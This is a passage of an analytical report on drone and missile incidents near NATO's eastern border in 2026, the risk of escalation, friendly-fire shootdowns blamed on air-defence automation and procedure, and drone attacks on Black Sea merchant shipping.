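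A low-flying cruise missile would leave much less time to decide. On flat ground, a radar with its antenna 20 metres up can detect a missile flying at 50 metres from about 47 km away. At 700 km/h, the missile covers that distance in four minutes. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres can detect the same missile from about 420 km, which gives 36 minutes. NATO's ambassadors held an emergency meeting on 23 November, and the alliance agreed to send Poland one of its AWACS radar aircraft, which is unarmed but gives people more time to decide.

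### The dispute over firing above Ukraine

At the same meeting, Poland asked its allies to consider shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine when they are heading for NATO territory. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, had already argued on BBC Radio 4 in September that destroying an approaching missile over Ukraine in self-defence was far better than letting its debris fall on someone in Poland (Izvestia Ukraine, 2026). He also suggested a no-fly zone over western Ukraine that would allow Lviv's airport to reopen. By late November he was calling it necessary defence to shoot down such missiles if Kyiv asked, according to *Poland's top diplomat calls Russian missiles near its border a direct threat* (Zoria, 2026).

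The argument against this is that Russia might see it as NATO joining the war. In its report on the debate, Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, noted that Moscow had repeatedly warned of the danger of direct NATO involvement. The proposal would also be hard to carry out. According to Meduza, it would require advance warning from Kyiv, permission to use Ukrainian airspace, coordination by NATO's top military command and the agreement of every ally. Poland's defence minister said that no country could do it alone.

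On 1 December Rutte said that allies had discussed the idea for years but had no consensus (Anadolu, *Kreu i NATO-s, Rutte*). He added that NATO's supreme commander had the tools he needed to defend allied territory. Several ministers backed Poland at their meeting the next day, and Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, warned that Russia would go further if allies failed to set limits (ABC News, 2026, *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones before they land*). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Poland had the right to shoot missiles down over Ukraine, probably in coordination with Kyiv (Katola, 2026, *After Russian missiles crash in Poland, Rubio backs Warsaw's right to down*). But the ministers reached no agreement (Stan, 2026, *„Fără consens”. Rutte recunoaște eșecul țărilor NATO*).

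The main difficulty is probably telling which missiles are heading for Poland, rather than the law. The UN Charter lets states help the victim of an armed attack defend itself, so a request from Kyiv would give NATO a fairly strong legal basis. But Lviv is only about 70 km from the border, so a missile flying west toward the city looks much like one that will carry on into Poland. If 100 missiles approached the border and three were going to cross it, NATO crews would have to shoot at many of the 97 aimed at Ukraine to be sure of stopping those three.

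Sikorski would welcome that result, as his proposal for a no-fly zone shows. But it would turn a narrow rule for protecting Poland into air defence for western Ukraine, and Russia could say so with some justification. Crews could reduce the problem by waiting until a missile had passed its last likely target in Ukraine, but they would then have only a minute or two to intercept it.

A smaller version of the policy looks defensible. Crews could fire from Polish territory, at Kyiv's request, only at missiles and drones that had almost reached the border. No NATO pilot would have to enter Ukraine and no Russian would be at risk. But the boundary would be less clear. At present both governments know that NATO shoots on its own side of the border, so neither has to guess how far NATO's help for Ukraine might extend. Firing 20 km into Ukraine could cause inadvertent escalation, because NATO might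 regard it as a minor extension of self-defence while Russia regarded it as entry into the war.

### How the incidents stayed contained

By autumn 2026, NATO pilots had shot down at least seven drones that year, one over Estonia and six over Romania. Russia denied responsibility, and its embassy in Bucharest threatened to respond to the expulsion of its employee. There are no public reports of Russia attacking NATO forces in retaliation for a shootdown, and NATO did not attack the Russian launch sites.

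As over Poland in 2025, the drones carried no crews, so Russia had no deaths to avenge. Human decisions also helped limit the risk of escalation. Commanders fired over the sea where they could, waited while a drone was above a city and withdrew permission to fire when one turned away. Romania blamed Russia for the incursions but admitted it had no proof of deliberate targeting. None of this reduced the number of incursions, because Russia kept attacking targets close to the borders.

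A government that has seen dozens of stray drones is less likely to mistake the next one for the start of a war, but more likely to dismiss one that Russia has sent on purpose. Tsahkna called for limits because of this second risk. Shooting at more drones is also dangerous, as the missile debris in Biržai showed.

The calm also depended a good deal on luck. If each of Romania's 44 finds up to October had carried an independent 2 per cent chance of killing several people, the chance of at least one such disaster would have been about 59 per cent. The true risk per find is unknown and may be much lower, since many finds are only fragments. But in Galați an armed drone hit a building full of people and injured two, both of whom survived.

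## Automated air defence and the risk of firing on the wrong aircraft

Shooting at a stray drone is safe only if the crew has identified it correctly. Since 2003, air-defence crews have shot down several friendly warplanes and airliners that they or their equipment misidentified. Drones make such mistakes more likely because they put more objects in the sky and leave crews less time to check each one.

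### From detection to firing

An air-defence system works in five steps. A radar detects an object when enough of the radar's signal bounces back. The system joins successive echoes into a track, which gives the object's speed, height and direction. It then classifies the object by type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or drone, and identifies whose it is. Finally, a person or a program decides whether to fire.

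Classification relies mostly on how the object moves, which doesn't reveal its nationality, so armies identify aircraft mainly by a radio exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the right code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken and airliners don't carry the military codes.

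Small drones make air defence harder because radar detects them at shorter range. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. If a fighter has a radar cross-section of 5 m² and a small drone has one of 0.01 m², a radar that detects the fighter at 200 km will detect the drone at 200 × (0.01 / 5)^¼, or about 42 km. Flying low shortens the distance further by keeping the drone below the radar's horizon for longer.

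Slow drones pose a different problem because radars usually ignore slow echoes to keep birds, rain and road traffic from filling the screen. A crew that lowers the speed threshold to detect drones will also detect birds, which makes Schelling's seagull example a practical problem.

If 30 drones come into range within five minutes and a crew needs 30 seconds to check each, it can check only ten. It has to let the others through, fire at them unchecked or leave the checking to software. A drone's speed can also leave the crew too little time to call headquarters. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reported that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

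### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine instead of checking for oneself. People either act on the machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

The design of the equipment encourages operators to rely on the software's judgement. The American Patriot system shows its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An operator who sees the icon for a missile has little else to go on. If the operator presses the button, a human has approved the attack, but without adding any information the software didn't already have.

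Trusting the software can still be the right policy, because a crew under heavy missile attack would be overwhelmed if it double-checked every track. The danger is that crews keep trusting it when most of the tracks they see are friendly.

| Aircraft | Who fired | Taken for | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 22 March 2003 | US Patriot battery, Kuwait | Anti-radiation missile | 2 |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003 | US Patriot battery, Iraq | Ballistic missile | 1 |
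| Ukraine International flight 752, 8 January 2020 | Iranian battery near Tehran | Cruise missile | 176 |
| US Navy F/A-18, 22 December 2024 | USS Gettysburg, Red Sea | Anti-ship cruise missile | 0 |
| Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, 25 December 2024 | Russian air defence near Grozny | Probably a drone | 38 |

Four of the five aircraft had just taken off or were returning to land. An aircraft heading for the airfield or carrier that a battery protects can look a lot like an incoming weapon.

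### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early in the American-led invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's findings. The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no answer and fired in self-defence.

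The Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria, based on the many such missiles available worldwide, were very broad. No part of the Patriot had broken, but the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed, most likely through a loss of power that the cockpit instruments didn't show.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little of that training on false alarms. The American inquiry found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

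Most of the other failures were procedural. The battery could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though the codes might not have helped if the transponder had no power. Whoever planned the return route had ignored the positions of the Patriots.

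Eleven days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over southern Iraq, killing its pilot, after the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. Reportedly, a headquarters had told the crew only to ready its launchers, but the launchers were set to automatic and the system fired. If so, nobody decided to fire at the jet, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had chosen to fire. Commanders then barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

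The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as many exercises had shown it would. It also found that batteries, warships and radar aircraft shared much less information than planners assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". In another incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

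The board recommended giving operators more control. The automation that contributed to the deaths of three allied airmen was there to make missile defence possible, and the board judged that defence a substantial success because Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas and stopped at least eight.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American bases in Iraq, in retaliation for the killing of its general Qassem Soleimani. It expected the United States to hit back, and its air defences were on alert for cruise missiles. A few hours later a battery near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just taken off. All 176 people on board died.

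According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign its radar with north, so the directions on the screen were off by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be coming from somewhere else. The operator reported the target, but the message didn't get through, and he fired without the required approval. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

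This account comes from Iran, the state responsible for the shootdown. If it is accurate, the radar worked as its crew had set it up, and two human errors, the bad alignment and the unauthorised shot, led directly to the deaths. The larger failure was procedural, because Iran kept the airport open while its air defence crews were expecting an attack. Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and Britain have taken Iran to the International Court of Justice over the shootdown.

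Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it. The United States never launched the attack that the battery was expecting, so any track the operator identified as hostile that morning would have been a misidentification.

### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. On 21 December 2024 the carrier's jets attacked the Houthis, an Iran-aligned movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Shortly before 2 a.m. the next day, the cruiser fired at an F/A-18 coming in to land.

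TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The two people in the jet saw the missile turn toward them and ejected. The cruiser then fired at a second jet. Its pilot sped up, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

The cruiser's equipment had been failing for weeks. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) system worked only intermittently, partly because of a software fault that also affected other ships. The ship kept losing its connection to Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

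The watch crew didn't know that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was down, because nobody had properly reported the faults. Crew members ignored or failed to hear calls to cease fire. The investigators held the captain responsible and concluded that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. By the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late for "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

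The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier and had taken no part in planning the strikes. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames poor joint training, weak cohesion and a crew that didn't challenge mistakes forcefully enough. It leaves out the faulty equipment, although the Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing defects in the combat system.

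Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, explains this case less well than it explains the Tornado case. The systems that should have identified the jets as friendly had stopped working, so the crew had too little information.

### Flight 8243 and the quarrel between Baku and Moscow

Three days after the Gettysburg fired, something struck an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 twice in quick succession as it was about to land at Grozny, in the Russian republic of Chechnya. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025) gives the time as 5:13 UTC. The pilots crossed the Caspian Sea and tried to land at Aktau, Kazakhstan, where the plane crashed, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

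Drones had been attacking the region. The Moscow Times' *Russian Missile Shot Down Azerbaijani Passenger Plane* (2024) reported that Azerbaijani officials soon said a Russian Pantsir-S, a short-range system with guns and missiles, had fired at the plane. They also said that GPS jamming had cut the plane's contact with air traffic controllers. If they were right, Russian defences against drones first disrupted the airliner's systems and then hit it.

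Moscow first blamed a bird strike, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). On 28 December President Vladimir Putin apologised to President Ilham Aliyev that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, and said that air defences had been repelling Ukrainian drones, but did not say that they had hit the plane. Aliyev demanded an admission the next day, as AFP's *Azerbaijan says Russia shot at plane before crash* (2024) reported. He complained that Moscow had spent days spreading false explanations, but did not claim that Russia had meant to hit an airliner.

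Putin did not admit Russia's role until October 2025, when he told Aliyev that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. He blamed technical faults and the presence of Ukrainian drones, and promised compensation.

Kazakhstan, which led the investigation, has been more cautious. It said in its interim report that "warhead elements" had presumably caused the damage but that it was impossible to establish the warhead's origin, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. A Kazakh deputy prime minister has promised a step-by-step account in the final report, according to Report.az's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*.

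The errors are harder to sort out here than in the other cases. Procedures clearly failed, since an airliner was still approaching Grozny while air defences were fighting drones. Putin cited "technical faults", which would be a machine error, but a government under pressure has good reason to prefer that explanation to a mistake by its crew. The public does not know what the crew saw on its screen or who ordered it to fire. Either software or a frightened operator may have labelled the airliner a drone.

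The dispute stayed diplomatic, and the governments were not close to war. A state in a more serious crisis with Russia would have had to decide what the destroyed airliner and the ten months of evasion meant together.

### Friendly fire in the Gulf, 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

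Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites sources familiar with preliminary findings, who said that a single Kuwaiti fighter launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country. Many people had assumed that automated ground systems were to blame, and New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated the case as a warning about such systems. If the preliminary findings are correct, a pilot made the final mistake, and the case is poor evidence against automation.

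Neither version is confirmed. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports that in June three men presented as Iranian pilots claimed on state television to have bombed an American base in Kuwait and caused the confusion. They said they had used two old F-5 jets, flying below 15 metres. Their account would help explain why a Kuwaiti pilot expected hostile jets as well as drones, but Iran had an obvious interest in claiming credit.

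An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and its pilot ejected safely. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that the preliminary American assessment attributes the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 or whether software played a role.

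These mistakes didn't widen the war, because the shooters and the victims were on the same side and soon knew it. In a crisis short of war, the first hours after such a mistake would be more dangerous. A government that lost three jets beside a rival's border might reasonably suspect the rival, and an ally that had fired by mistake might not realise it at once.

### Why the same alarm means less in peacetime

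A smaller share of an air defence system's alarms are correct when most tracks are harmless, just as drones that select their own targets make more mistakes in a city than at the front. Suppose a system raises the alarm for 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a tense peace, perhaps one track in 1,000 is hostile, so about 9 per cent of alarms would be correct. In a mass raid over closed airspace, nine in ten tracks might be hostile, so more than 99 per cent of alarms would be correct.

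| Per 100,000 tracks | Tense peace | Mass raid |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 100 | 90,000 |
| Harmless tracks | 99,900 | 10,000 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 85,500 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 99.9% |

A crew that always trusts the alarm will almost always be right during a raid but wrong about ten times out of eleven in peacetime, even though the equipment is equally good in both.

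In 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, there were 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. With the error rates above, a battery monitoring all of them would have raised about nine correct alarms and 410 false ones. Patriot did far better, firing at two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights, though many of those flights never came near a battery. Friendly aircraft still made up two of the eleven targets it fired at.

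During a crisis, a crew doesn't know what share of contacts are hostile. The operator near Tehran believed he faced the situation in the table's right-hand column, but no hostile missile was coming. Fear also leads crews to accept weaker evidence, as in Schelling's model, which raises the false-alarm rate when alarms are already unreliable.

Better equipment alone would have to be far more accurate to solve the problem. For nine alarms in ten to be correct in the peacetime example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,500. A second check is more promising. If hostile aircraft always fail an IFF query and 2 per cent of harmless aircraft also fail it, checking every alarm leaves 95 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so 83 per cent are correct.

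Having the crew check the software's classification works only if the two checks fail independently. The Patriot software had already counted the Tornado's missing IFF reply as one of the signs of a missile, so the crew learned almost nothing new when it queried the track and again got no reply.

The other remedy is to close the airspace to civilian flights. If that cuts the number of harmless tracks from 99,900 to 900, only nine false alarms remain and 91 per cent of alarms are correct. Closing the airspace would probably have saved both airliners. But it is expensive, and a government that suddenly grounds civilian flights in a crisis may look as though it is preparing to attack.

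### Interceptor drones on NATO's eastern border

Interceptor drones, small drones built to hit other drones, are spreading along the border where NATO fighter pilots have fired on intruders since September 2025. The Merops system, which Poland and Romania have bought, fits on a pickup truck. Its drones can use onboard software to close in on a target when jamming cuts off radio and satellite signals. Each drone costs about $15,000, while an air-to-air missile like the one that hit the house in Wyryki costs several hundred thousand dollars.

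Early on 27 November 2026, Latvia launched an interceptor, scrambled fighter jets and warned people in the Ludza area after a drone briefly crossed its eastern border. Cole (2026) reports in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that the interceptor flew back to its launch site. The Latvian military did not say whose drone it was or whether anything had destroyed it. Ukraine had been attacking Russia's nearby Leningrad region that night, so the drone may have been Ukrainian.

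The weapon's ability to return is the most interesting detail for crisis stability because it gives the crew more time to decide, whereas most new weapons leave less. The crew can launch early, take a closer look and call the weapon back if it changes its mind. A missile that misses its target falls to the ground, as one did in Lithuania two weeks earlier.

Ukraine is automating its interceptors much further. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) reported in June that one system automates 95 per cent of an interception and had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. According to 24 Канал, the automated process runs from launch to the destruction of the target. The percentage is a poor measure of human control, because the remaining 5 per cent could be deciding to attack or placing the drone on its launcher.

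Ukraine also plans launchers that can release many interceptors at once after a person gives approval. If that approval covers the whole salvo, the operator in effect accepts every target the software listed, without the individual checks that could reveal that one of 20 targets is a helicopter.

Air defence software that works well in Ukraine might not be safe in Latvia or Poland. Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in February 2022, so an unknown slow aircraft there at night is very likely to be hostile. Airliners, air ambulances and private planes still fly over Latvia and Poland. A light propeller plane flies at about the same speed as a Shahed and may not carry a transponder.

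### Whether cheap defence calms a crisis

Supporters of these weapons can reply that the alternative is worse. A government that can't shoot down an intruding drone must either ignore it, which may invite more, or retaliate against the country that sent it. A cheap and reliable interceptor lets the government defend its territory without killing anyone or striking the other country.

Events in 2026 support this, since Russia is not publicly known to have attacked allied forces in response to NATO pilots shooting down drones. Good defences also reduce what an attacker could gain from a surprise drone strike, which Schelling called *h*. A well-known drawback of missile defences is that a state able to block retaliation may feel freer to strike first. Short-range interceptors raise little such concern because they can't stop ballistic missiles.

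But crews fire more often when interceptors are cheap. Suppose fighter pilots shoot at six drones a year, with a 1 per cent chance each time of hurting someone on the ground or in another aircraft. Crews using interceptor drones might make each shot five times safer but fire 60 times a year, because the interceptors are cheap and always available. The expected number of accidents would double, from 0.06 to 0.12 a year. However, the extra shots would also stop armed drones that would otherwise have flown on, perhaps into another apartment block like the one in Galați.

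Cheap interceptors also move the decision to fire down the chain of command. A prime minister may hear about a fighter pilot's request to fire, but will not be consulted about launching a $15,000 interceptor drone. This helps keep small incidents from escalating, but the only people who check the target may be a junior crew at a border post, with a few minutes to decide and a list of icons to work from.

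The argument that interceptors help keep a crisis calm is convincing for a lone drone over fields or the sea, when a person checks the target through the interceptor's camera before it strikes. It is much weaker when software identifies the target and civilian aircraft are still flying. Shooting down a Russian or Belarusian aircraft by mistake would cause the kind of crisis that the interceptor was bought to prevent.

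## Drone attacks on shipping in the Black Sea

In October 2026 drones hit nine merchant ships off Romania and Bulgaria and sank at least four of them. By mid-November the attacks at sea had left more than 20 seafarers missing and feared dead, while stray drones on land had injured two people in Romania that year.

Some of the weapons were naval drones, uncrewed boats carrying explosives. Ukraine developed them in 2022 to fight Russia's much larger navy, and Russia later built naval drones too.

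### How Ukraine steers its naval drones

Ukraine's best-known sea drones are the Magura, which its military intelligence service operates, and the Sea Baby, which belongs to the security service (SBU). The Magura V5 is about 5.5 metres long and sits so low that little besides its camera and antennas shows above the waves. It can carry roughly 300 kg of explosives for several hundred kilometres. The Sea Baby is slightly larger and carries more.

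An operator on land watches the boat's video over a satellite link, usually Starlink. An autopilot can follow waypoints during the long approach, but near the target the operator takes over, picks the ship and steers until impact, much as with an ordinary FPV drone. In October 2025 the SBU presented a Sea Baby with a range of more than 1,500 km and said that artificial intelligence would help it tell friend from foe. This could mean that the software labels vessels on the operator's screen or that it chooses targets by itself.

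Jamming works less well against a drone boat's Starlink link than against an FPV drone's radio, because the boat's antenna forms a narrow beam toward the sky and picks up little from a jammer near the horizon. This helps offset the jammer's advantage of being closer than the satellite. Starlink satellites orbit about 550 km up, so a jammer 10 km from the boat, transmitting with equal power, would have a signal (550 / 10)² = 3,025 times as strong before accounting for the antenna's direction. The target also has little time to respond. An antenna 20 metres up on a warship has a line of sight to a boat half a metre above the water only within about 21 km, which the boat covers in 18 minutes at 70 km/h. Waves usually hide the boat from radar until it is much closer.

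The link depends on the company that runs the satellites. In September 2022 its owner, Elon Musk, a private citizen, helped to stop an attack that the Ukrainian government had ordered. Ukrainian boats heading for the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost their connection because Starlink did not work near Crimea, and they washed ashore. Musk later said he had refused an emergency request to switch it on because he did not want to be complicit in a major escalation.

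Later attacks succeeded, and in five weeks of early 2024 Magura sea drones sank the missile corvette Ivanovets, the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov and the patrol ship Sergey Kotov. Missiles had done much of the earlier damage, including sinking the flagship Moskva. Together, missiles and sea drones drove most of the fleet from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, on Russia's own coast. In May 2025 Ukraine said that Maguras carrying anti-aircraft missiles had shot down two Russian fighters.

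Russia has copied Ukraine's use of naval drones, and one of its own hit the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship Simferopol near the mouth of the Danube in August 2025. Cook (2026) reports in *Russian drones sank civilian ship on NATO’s doorstep, official says* that Estonian intelligence has since warned of attack units of such boats in all of Russia's fleets. An explosive boat in the western Black Sea in 2026 could therefore belong to either side.

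### From warships to merchant ships

In July 2023 Russia and Ukraine each announced that they might treat ships sailing to the other's ports as carriers of military cargo. The next month a Ukrainian naval drone damaged the Russian tanker SIG near the Kerch Strait.

On 28 November 2025, Sea Baby drones hit two empty tankers, the Kairos and the Virat, about 28 and 35 nautical miles (52 and 65 km) off the Turkish coast. Both flew Gambia's flag and were sailing to Novorossiysk to load Russian oil. The crews survived. An SBU official claimed the attack, so there was no doubt about who had chosen the targets. A week later, the damaged Kairos was stranded off the Bulgarian town of Ahtopol.

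President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called the attack a worrying escalation and said Turkey could not excuse strikes in its economic zone. His government summoned diplomats from both Ukraine and Russia but did not retaliate. On 2 December President Vladimir Putin threatened to step up attacks on Ukrainian ports and the ships using them, and to cut Ukraine off from the sea. The Midvolga-2, a Russian-flagged tanker carrying sunflower oil, was hit the same day, and this time Ukraine denied involvement.

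Korshak (2026), in *Black Sea Naval War Hots Up as Russia, Ukraine Trade Fiery Attacks*, writes that both militaries had mostly left civilian ships alone until a weekend in July 2026. This understates the earlier attacks on tankers, but the scale did change. MarineLink's *Black Sea Maritime War Spreads as NATO Faces Growing Security Threat* (2026), a Reuters analysis, cites figures from the shipping security firm Ambrey showing that the two sides hit 317 merchant and other vessels in the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov between May and October, compared with 74 in the previous six months.

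Ukraine carried out 137 attacks on ships from July to September that year, and Russia carried out 92. In September, Russia's grain exports through the two seas were 94 per cent lower than a year earlier, and Ukraine's seaborne grain exports were 61 per cent lower.

Other counts differ widely. A NATO official told Cook that the two sides had attacked 442 commercial vessels in the Black Sea by early November, while Hürriyet Daily News' *Ankara presses for halt to Black Sea ship attacks* put the number at 73 by 9 October, 52 of them linked to Turkey. The counts must cover different things, perhaps because some include small craft or ships in port.

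Ukraine suspended operations at its Black Sea ports in late July and sent more of its grain down the Danube, through Romania's Sulina Canal and south along the Romanian coast. As a result, the ships that Russia wanted to stop were sailing in waters beside NATO countries.

### Nine ships in October 2026

| Date | Ship and flag | Place | Reported weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | Royad Mammadov (described as Turkish) | Off Romania | Drone, type unclear | Rescue operation |
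| 6 October | Alfa Watan (Togo) | Bulgaria's economic zone | Air and naval drones | Sank |
| 6 October | Able (Palau) | Bulgaria's economic zone | Air and naval drones | Fire |
| 13 October | HS Dignity (Guinea-Bissau) | 15 nautical miles off Bulgaria | Drone, type unclear | Sank |
| 13 October | Chelsea 3 (Malta) | 18 nautical miles off Bulgaria | Three drones, type unclear | Hit |
| 14 October | Yara J (Comoros) | Romanian territorial waters | Probably a flying drone | Fire |
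| 14–15 October | Wine Trader (San Marino) | Off Romania | Drones, type unclear | Fire |
| 23 October | Khoryv (Comoros) | 13 nautical miles off Romania | Drone, type unclear | Sank |
| 28 October | Contship Jet (Liberia) | Off Bulgaria, within 24 nautical miles | Three naval drones | Sank |

The Yara J, an empty tanker from Turkey, was anchored near Sulina, waiting for better weather before loading at a Danube port, when a drone struck it. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Drone strikes Comoros-flagged oil tanker off the coast of Romania* (2026) reports that all 17 crew members, from Syria, India and Iran, were unharmed. That evening the Romanian defence ministry had tracked several flying objects over the sea, one of which vanished from radar above the water, so the tanker was likely hit by a flying drone.

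The Khoryv sent a distress signal nine days later from just outside Romanian waters. According to MarineLink's *Romania Blames Russia for Ship Strike, Sinking* (2026), rescuers saved nine of the ship's 13 Ukrainian and Azerbaijani sailors and recovered one body, leaving three missing.

Early casualty reports were confused. On 15 October, Euronews' *Romania says eight people missing after fire on tanker* (2026) placed the fire in Romania's territorial waters, but the only ship known to have been hit there that night was the Yara J, whose crew was unharmed. The eight may have been aboard the Wine Trader. The next day, Hürriyet Daily News' *Drone strikes in Black Sea raise fears of Russian escalation* reported two dead and at least 25 missing, and after the Khoryv sank, Reuters counted about 30 dead or missing. By 17 November, Reuters reported more than 20 missing, whom rescuers feared dead.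 The later totals are also rough, partly because officials did not at first know how many people had been aboard the Alfa Watan.

### What guided the weapons

Most reports say only "drone", which could mean an aircraft or a boat. The evidence of a naval drone is strongest for the Contship Jet, because the crew of a French patrol aircraft photographed one before it hit the ship. MarineLink's *Drone Strike Sinks Vessel Off Bulgaria Coast* (2026) reports both air and sea drones in the attack of 6 October.

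A stray drone at sea usually falls into the water, and almost nobody notices. If a drone comes down at random in a 10 km by 10 km square of sea containing one cargo ship, 149 metres long and 23 metres wide, the chance that it lands on the ship is about 1 in 29,000. With 20 such ships at anchor in the square, the chance that it hits one of them is still only about 1 in 1,500. Nine hits in a month therefore mean that a person or a program aimed at a ship each time.

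Fixed coordinates would not have been enough to hit a moving ship. The Contship Jet sank off Cape Kaliakra, about 400 km from Crimea. If the boats came from Crimea at 40 km/h, the trip took ten hours, during which a container ship at 25 km/h covers 250 km. Merchant ships broadcast their positions by radio, so a crew on land could have sent the boats new coordinates, but something still had to steer them into the hull. Even the anchored Yara J would have been hard to hit using coordinates, because a ship swings around its anchor as the wind shifts. Map matching does not help over open water.

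That leaves three possibilities: an operator with a video link, a target lock, or software that searches for ships and chooses one. There is no public evidence of which one guided any of the October weapons. An operator is the simplest explanation for the naval drones, because Ukraine had used that method for four years and Russia was copying it. Autonomous target selection is also possible, because ships stand out against water much better than trucks do against a town, so image-recognition software can find them fairly easily.

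### Who blamed whom

Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, said after the attack of 6 October that it was unclear whether the drones were Russian or Ukrainian, but Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said they were Russian. A week later, with eleven more sailors missing, Bulgaria summoned the Russian ambassador (Schuler 2026, *11 Missing as Drone Attacks Strike Two Ships Near NATO Waters*). Radev then told parliament that Ukraine had no reason to attack its own ships and crews and that the attacks benefited Russia, but added, "The problem is that we cannot prove it."

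After the Khoryv sank, Romanian President Nicușor Dan called the attack on the ship part of Russia's escalation, and Euronews' *Romanya ve AB, Karadeniz'deki yeni İHA saldırısından Rusya'yı sorumlu tutuyor* (2026) reports that the European Commission also blamed Moscow. Romania accused Russia of "systematic" strikes on civilian ships, but in early November it was still waiting for forensic evidence before attributing individual attacks.

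Attribution is firmest for the Contship Jet. A week after the sinking, the NATO official told Cook that the design of the electronics showed the boats were Russian-made, and that a second intelligence source had identified them with "100 percent certainty". The official did not elaborate, and Radev still would not confirm it. Radev's argument about motive makes it unlikely that Ukraine used captured Russian boats, though this is possible in principle.

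Russia denies targeting Ukraine's neighbours with drones, but it has announced attacks on merchant ships. In July its defence ministry said that two jet-powered Geran-4 drones had hit a freighter in port, according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Freighter in Odessa Region's Port of Chernomorsk* (2026). Two weeks later the ministry announced a drone attack on a bulk carrier at sea, which Sputnik's *Russian Drones Hammer Ukrainian Military Bulk Carrier in Black Sea's Northwestern Waters* (2026) described as carrying military cargo. gCaptain's *Russia Says It Hit Two Cargo Vessels And Ukrainian Logistics Hubs* (2026) reported another such claim on 25 October, two days after the Khoryv sank, and gCaptain's *Russia Says It Hit Three Cargo Ships In Black Sea* (2026) reported one more on 8 November.

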